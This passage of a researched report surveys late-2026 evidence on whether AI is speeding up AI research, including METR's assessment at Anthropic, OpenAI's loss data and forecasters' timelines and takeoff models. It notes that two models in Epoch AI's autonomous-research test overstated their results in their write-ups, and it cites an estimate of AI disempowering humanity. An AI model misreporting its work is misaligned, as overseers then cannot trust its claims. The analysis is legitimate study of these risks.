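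METR (2026) criticized a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for having too few respondents, offering answers that were too coarse, and framing its questions badly. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing reply as a "no". METR still agreed that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence other than the survey.

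Counting output avoids asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that each contributor now merges eight times as much code a day into the company's shared programs as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues, in a July 2026 piece summarised in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

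A simple model of this kind shows how eight can turn into two. Suppose that coding and everything else combine like this:

research output = coding^a × everything else^(1−a)

In this model, a researcher spends the same share of the week on coding however fast coding gets, so eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^a. That factor is 1.5 if *a* is one fifth, 2 if it is one third, and 2.8 if it is one half.

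The eightfold rise in code counts against the assumption, which a sceptic might make, that every project needs a fixed amount of code, unless AI writes the same thing at greater length or much of the extra code is barely worth having. On that assumption, if coding took a third of the week and became instant, researchers would finish 1.5 times as many projects and write only 1.5 times as much code.

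METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one well-known benchmark. Anthropic uses a stricter standard than passing a test, counting only code that a person or an automated system has accepted. Still, nobody has published an estimate of the value of the additional code that AI produces.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and METR published the results on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly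 to analyse the data.

This access was limited. Anthropic could turn down requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not provide them. One METR researcher had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the researcher's work.

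The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models that Anthropic never released, and noted the date on which each became available to most employees. It then compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. The result depends on how one fits the data:

| Data and method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
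|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An earlier estimate, without the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. Much of the wider range comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty varies among the test tasks, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

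METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Someone looking only at public models could also argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old pace. A larger model could produce such a jump without any faster research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this was a reasonable reading but thinks the unreleased models rule it out, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also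 fit them quite well.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the current pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, it would have been about 1.2 times without AI.

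### What METR could not publish

METR's guess of 80% is the hardest part to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including measures of progress in algorithms, key intermediate results, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That worry is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders to trust METR's judgment on the question the assessment was meant to answer. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

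Some of the public evidence suggests that AI contributed to the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

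In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason for the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

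### From twelve to two

In October 2026 Anthropic's staff voted in informal polls on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. Their average answer was about twelve times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people had voted by adding emoji to messages. But a twelvefold gain at the desk could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

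1. Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods. Suppose that each used to supply half the progress and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, methods must then improve three times as fast (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. To find better methods, researchers need both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and assumes methods are improving two to three times as fast, which would need four to nine times the labour.
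3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour must keep growing to maintain the pace. She guesses that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as fast.

The close agreement between ten and twelve depends heavily on the square root in the second step, which is an assumption. If labour mattered twice as much as chips for experiments, the same step would need only about three to five times the labour. METR's assessment measures how fast scores are rising but not how much each further point adds to research, so it can't show whether the feedback has passed the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

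### Why a faster trend does not show its cause

The revenue of AI companies shows how a trend can speed up without a new cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. As Anthropic's share of the combined revenue rose, the total grew faster, even if neither company's own growth rate increased.

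Something similar may have happened with the benchmark scores. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, according to Epoch AI. The speed-up came with reasoning models, when AI agents were still too weak to have done much of the research. Epoch AI can't identify a single cause even for that earlier change, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same few months.

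In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not change then, but it sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from training reasoning models, but a year or more later than OpenAI. If so, the overlap in timing with coding agents would be a coincidence.

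This explanation also fits METR's view of late 2025 and the 1.4 figure for all developers. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024, so it includes most of OpenAI's faster progress, and adding OpenAI's models should make the later change look smaller. But METR's researchers saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not, and they still came to think that AI was mainly responsible by October. Outsiders without that evidence can reasonably give the rival explanation more weight than METR does.

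### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning training doesn't affect this measure. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

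overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

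METR fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The speedup is surprising because, on the usual scaling curve, the yearly fall should shrink if compute grows steadily.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning. Progress before that was uneven too. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year.

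In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as bringing together the results of two years of research. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could also use the larger supply of chips that had become available in the meantime. Under the 2020 scaling formula, cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly 40 times the compute, or an equivalent combination of more chips and better methods. That estimate is rough because the formula came from much smaller models and different text, but it isn't an absurd amount to make up after a long delay.

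The measurements may also be imperfect. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published figures account for this. OpenAI also says the test sample is small. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Even if the break is real, it may not mean that models are becoming useful any faster. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he points out that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's nor METR's index of capabilities shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is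 because models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. A model may get much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at working through a long problem.

Another possibility is that the capability indexes miss some of the improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Once a model can do nearly everything on a test, further improvement barely raises its score.

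### Leaving the research to AI

The evidence so far concerns people working with AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of what models could do alone. Epoch AI chose a recently published training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Models that had never seen the paper on this technique had to invent something that worked as well, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

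GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, whose training data included the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

This comparison is demanding for the models because researchers published the human technique after it had succeeded. Plenty of good researchers given the same budget would have found nothing comparable. A group of human researchers who hadn't read the paper would be a fairer control. Results on a single technique are also little evidence of how models would do on others. But the overstated write-ups are a problem under any comparison, since someone would have to check the models' claims before building on them.

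In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published answers to. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both results. They were well placed to spot mistakes, though they may also have preferred their own approach, and two questions are a very small sample.

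### Do these results conflict?

AI can double the pace of research without being able to do research alone. If it makes nine tenths of a researcher's work almost instant and leaves only choosing ideas and judging results, the researcher works ten times as fast. When Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues removed the researcher's part, the work got worse. METR found much the same at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though staff saw "signs of life".

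Models' weakness in choosing ideas matters more for future progress, because if they don't get better at it, human judgment will become the bottleneck and the speed-up could level off.

The slowdown in METR's trial also doesn't contradict the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, because the two results are more than a year apart and involve very different models. But the trial does give a reason to distrust the staff's number, and nobody has successfully repeated the trial with the tools of late 2026. The disagreement between OpenAI's loss and the capability indexes is harder to dismiss, since both describe progress over the same months.

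### Telling the causes apart

A company could start by estimating how much of its faster progress extra researchers and chips would explain. Suppose its methods are improving twice as fast as before. Under Cotra's square-root formula, having twice as many researchers and twice as many chips for experiments as its old trend would have given it would explain the whole speedup (√(2 × 2) = 2). Having only 20% more of each would explain a factor of 1.2, leaving a factor of about 1.7. That remainder would include any contribution from AI, along with luck, better management and anything else the company didn't count.

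An AI company could measure how much its methods had improved by retraining old and new models with equal amounts of compute. It could then trace where each useful idea came from. METR has tried this in public by classifying the contributions of people and agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Credit would often be harder to divide in a large company, because a person may choose an idea that AI suggested, or think of one after seeing the results of an experiment AI ran.

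A controlled experiment would give better evidence of cause. The company could give a new internal model to half its research teams, chosen at random, a month before the rest. It could then compare how many of each group's ideas still worked in larger training runs, since AI can increase the amount of code without improving the research. The delay would have to be long enough for ideas to reach those runs, and teams would have to avoid sharing what they found. Some teams might refuse to wait, as METR's programmers did.

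Outsiders can look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research by tracking models' scores and loss over time. If Anthropic merely caught up with OpenAI in training reasoning models, its scores should keep rising at roughly the new, steady pace. If better AI keeps making research faster, they should rise at an increasing rate, unless harder problems cancel the gain. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and chips.

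## How forecasters weigh the routes now

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over AI research in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a median date of 2040 for full automation. Much of the gap comes from their disagreement about how likely an accelerating route is.

### From a route to a date

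Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to an accelerating route, on which AI does most AI research and progress keeps speeding up. If that is what happens, she thinks human-level AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030. She gives the other 60% to a gradual route, on which people keep doing most of the improving, and there the chance of arrival by 2030 is only 10%. (All these figures are invented.) Her overall chance is:

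(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.28 + 0.06 = 34%

If she changes only her view of the route, the answer moves a long way:

| Chance of the accelerating route | Chance of human-level AI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 40% | 34% |
| 60% | 46% |
| 80% | 58% |

Suppose the forecaster sees a new measurement that she thinks is three times as likely on the accelerating route as on the gradual one. Her odds on the accelerating route rise from 40:60 to 120:60, a probability of two thirds, and her overall chance of arrival rises from 34% to 50%. A colleague who starts from the same numbers but thinks the measurement is only 1.5 times as likely ends up at 40%. A third forecaster might use a stricter definition of human-level AI that halves the chance of arrival on each route, lowering the original 34% to 17%. So forecasters can disagree about a date because they disagree about the feedback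 loop, the evidence or the definition, and most disputes in late 2026 involve all three.

### From *AI 2027* to longer estimates and back

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took that year for the group's central forecast, so in November 2025 the writers added a note explaining that they had thought 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 itself and spreads the other 70% over the following decades has a median later than their most likely year.

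At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His group based the estimate mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. They decided what time horizon an automated coder would need and how quickly the horizon doubles.

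Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the median to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because new models kept to the fast recent trend. He had also cut the task that AI must complete 80% of the time from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Suppose that AI can already do one-hour tasks with that reliability (an invented starting point). Three working years are about 6,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings, which take 69 months at the old rate. One working year is 11 doublings, which take 44 months at the new rate, so these two fairly modest revisions bring the date forward by about two years.

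In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would become 51, moving superintelligence to mid-2029. Without counting any help from AI, they expected it to take even longer because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

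In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a guide. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate how many times faster AI makes engineers, minus one, because a factor of one means no help. To use invented figures again, if AI makes engineers three times as fast, this measure is two. If it doubled every five months, it would reach 32 after twenty months, and engineers would be working 33 times as fast. The group's dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By that the group means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

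Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The update came out in November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months later in *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario. In February, the group had been behind that scenario.

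### The November extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues reached their date in several ways.

| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing what to research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
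| A simple model of Tom Davidson's | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own full model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

The straight-line method and the extrapolation of Anthropic's task shares both assume that progress continues at its recent pace, so further automation would make the date earlier than they predict. The estimate from the staff reports could be too early, because people may overstate how much AI helps them, or too late, because an exponential curve may rise too slowly.

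The fourth method concerns how much each further point of capability speeds up research, which Cunningham and colleagues could not measure. Lifland and colleagues infer that this amount has been rising, and they extend the rise in a straight line. If the staff's reports are accurate, the resulting date is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of the gain has come since then, so the rise has been steeper and the date is July.

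Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if a software-only explosion happens, with AI repeatedly improving AI software. It therefore gives people who doubt that feedback loop no reason to expect superintelligence that soon.

The six methods are far from independent, so their similar answers are weaker support than they appear. Most of them use METR's estimate, the staff's reports or Anthropic's own data, and a mistake in those would shift several dates at once. The group also wrote the update in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

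### A model that expected a smaller speed-up

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the most elaborate method and is probably the least reliable. The full model simulates many futures, varying its uncertain inputs. In August, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model assigned less than a 4% probability to AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated futures that matched METR's figure and looked at when a superhuman researcher arrived in them.

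In the futures that remain, AI typically chooses research directions about as well as a median human researcher by September 2026, and full automation follows in February 2027. In the model, then, a speed-up of 1.7 happens shortly before full automation. The model had forecast full automation around the end of 2028, which helps to explain why it gave a low probability to that speed-up two years earlier. The group looked for the mistake in both the inputs and the structure of the model but reached no strong conclusion.

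The filtered date of February could be about right if AI is further along than the group thought. It is too early if AI at a given level of ability is more useful than the model assumes, because a speed-up of 1.7 can then arrive well before full automation. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in a typical surviving future. This is some evidence that the model underestimates how useful AI is at a given level of ability.

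### How strong is the loop?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that this will happen in the next three years and fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil argues that nobody has enough evidence to be confident in the software feedback loop, but he doesn't claim that it is too weak.

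His numbers resemble those in the invented example. He can have a median of 2040 and still take an explosion before 2030 seriously, because he puts most of his probability on a slower route. The two men agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% mattered less than it seemed, since either was reason enough to plan. Kokotajlo expects present weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people, to disappear quickly once research accelerates. Erdil thinks the supply of data is one of the things that might stop research from accelerating.

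Paul Christiano now gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The forecast is compatible with his 2018 essay, which argued that AI would give a little help before it gave a lot, since AI did give modest help first. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that a system trained entirely inside a data center could learn well enough from real experience that people would have little chance of competing with it. If so, slow experiments in the outside world would not hold AI back for long.

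Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast more sharply. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He had seen AI improve quickly in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and he thinks AI research is another.

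His reasoning, which he set out more fully in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), has three steps:

1. AI research has checkable measures of success, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.
2. Better learning methods spread beyond the task that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and they first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.
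3. An AI that is good only at AI research could therefore build successors that are good at nearly everything. Patel imagines a single year with as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is choosing what to measure and collecting data that a system can't game. Patel answered with a study he helped run on data and architectures from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and generating artificial text, which machine learning researchers can do without experts in other fields.

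That is a good answer for pretraining, but the general measures of capability showed no similar jump when OpenAI's loss suddenly improved in 2026. A clear measure may not be enough either, since the models in Epoch AI's test had one and still fell far short of the human technique.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, thinks the feedback loop of AI improving AI is much too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. He argues that each further gain needs exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that developers may need better AI merely to keep up the present pace. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and concedes that he may be underestimating it, as many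 forecasters have.

Naam's gap is much wider than the one Cunningham and colleagues found. By their historical average, doubling the loop's strength would be more than enough to make it self-sustaining. Naam also wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. That claim is harder to maintain given METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, though a loop can speed up research considerably without sustaining itself. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, doubted that the dispute matters much, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

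### How much should METR's finding count?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's conclusions but later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes two complaints about how others used those conclusions. The assessment covers only AI research. Someone who thinks AI will lack the data to master other kinds of work can accept every number in it and still expect superintelligence to be far off.

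Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. If Anthropic's experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, then according to a model from Redwood Research, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks it very likely that experiment compute grew faster than usual, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

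He also finds the claimed gains in labour implausible. By his calculation, if AI had made a company's researchers seven times as fast, the company should be willing to lose 98% of them, or 91% of its chips for experiments, before giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply researchers are only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

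These figures weaken the case for AI as the main cause, but they leave much unexplained. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4, while METR's main estimate was 1.9. OpenAI's question also compared new models with GPT-5.2, which already helped, and its researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's. Tadepalli thinks the true benefit was larger than the survey implies. But he also notes that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public models in 2026, which would be surprising if secret internal models gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage.

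Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has revised a forecast in the other direction. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the autumn of 2025, Greenblatt gave this a chance of about 6%, taking it to include the full automation of AI research. On METR's trend, AI would be able to complete 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. Greenblatt thought automating research engineering by then would need progress far faster than every trend, and that breakthroughs big enough to cause that happen about once a decade. He thought such AI was more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

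In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reported that AI could handle tasks about 20 times as long as METR's measurements suggest, provided that checking the result took little effort or expense. The forecast had been about 4 times as long. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's ordinary work, AI could handle only those a half or a third as long as METR's measurements suggest. The length of task AI can handle therefore differs by a factor of 40 to 60 between the two kinds of work, which may be why some people see nearly complete automation and others see none.

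Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below even. He agrees with the direction in which people moved their forecasts but thinks some moved too far in response to one assessment, because it mostly confirmed what the companies had already been saying and because past measurements are noisy. With exponential growth, a small error in the rate of acceleration becomes a large error in the date. If companies don't slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

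Forecasters who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. But 18 months is a short test, and during a boom anyone who habitually predicts rapid change will score well. Success at predicting benchmark scores is also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict whether research will keep accelerating once people no longer do it.

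### Which event, and who judges it?

The forecasts look more similar, or at least easier to compare, when listed with their events and deadlines. The first three assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | End of 2027 | 35 to 65% |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | November 2027 | About 1 in 3 |
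| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Erdil | Software-only intelligence explosion | November 2029 | 10 to 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AGI on sale, under a strict test | 2050 | About 40% |

Mowshowitz lists several other events that people conflate when they talk about timelines, including AI's first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The panel's test adds conditions on price and availability that Christiano's event lacks. Those conditions might account for a few years of delay but not plausibly for decades, so the panel must also have doubted that AI would soon be that capable, at least before METR's assessment appeared.

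An earlier question to the same panel shows how much wording can matter. In 2025 the institute described three levels of AI ability the world might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher, but human-run laboratories still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

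The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that even the slowest scenario included a great deal of progress, and that without an option for stagnation, respondents might take rapid change for granted. One of the survey's authors replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the level described in the slow scenario.

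A year later, the critic seems to have been wrong about mathematics. Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the subject, although it can't do his video editing. AI has passed the mathematics part of the slow scenario four years early. The critic may be right about robots, since forecasters on Metaculus did not expect ones that could do such chores until 2032.

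The institute accepted a second objection, that the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. If all the panelists were sure of a future on the border between "moderate" and "rapid", they might all predict a split vote. The critic compared this to asking what share of volcano experts will say that a volcano has erupted, a question to which anyone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 100%. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

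No large survey of AI researchers reflects these events yet. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the most recent one was the AI Impacts survey, which was published in a journal in October 2025 but conducted in 2023. Its respondents had therefore not yet seen a reasoning model or an AI that did much of its developers' research.

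## Economic growth if machines take over tasks gradually

Most forecasts made in late 2026 are about what AI will be able to do. They don't give a date for any change in output or wages, because firms still have to buy the systems, reorganise their work and find customers for whatever extra they produce.

### The speed of abilities and the speed of effects

Tom Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effects on the world grow. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He expected actual use to spread more slowly, taking about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

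In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts a task as one that AI can do only if changing the workflow would be profitable and would take less than a year in an organisation that made it a priority. Many organisations won't make it a priority. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers whose jobs are at risk will resist, and people may not want to hand decisions to a machine even when they have good evidence that it is safe.

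Davidson held this view only weakly, because effects could also arrive faster than abilities. A company whose AI is speeding up its own research may keep its best systems for that work and start selling them only when the gains run out. Customers would then get several years of progress at once, and the new systems might be very good at overcoming obstacles such as regulators' doubts. The ten-year guess also assumes that AI does what people intend. If AI systems turned against people, their effects would no longer depend on how quickly firms adopted them. Davidson put the chance that AI could disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy at about 15%, an estimate he called especially shaky. He equated that sum with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks.

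Economic output is therefore a poor early indicator of what AI can do, but a reasonable measure of how much AI has changed ordinary life. Several writers have used it to define takeoff.

### A slow takeoff would still break every record

Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. To double in four years, output must grow by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

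The shortest doubling of economic output in the historical figures that Davidson uses took 15 years and ended in 1977. Output grew about 4.7% a year over that period, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense includes four years of growth at about four times that rate.

Christiano's definition of slow and fast takeoff depends on how abruptly growth rises. Output may eventually double every few months in either case, but in a slow takeoff there are first some years of extraordinary but less rapid growth. AI Impacts looked for times when world output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so a fast takeoff would have no precedent since prehistory. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are very rough, however.

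A slow takeoff could also feel sudden. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year and human output stays at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
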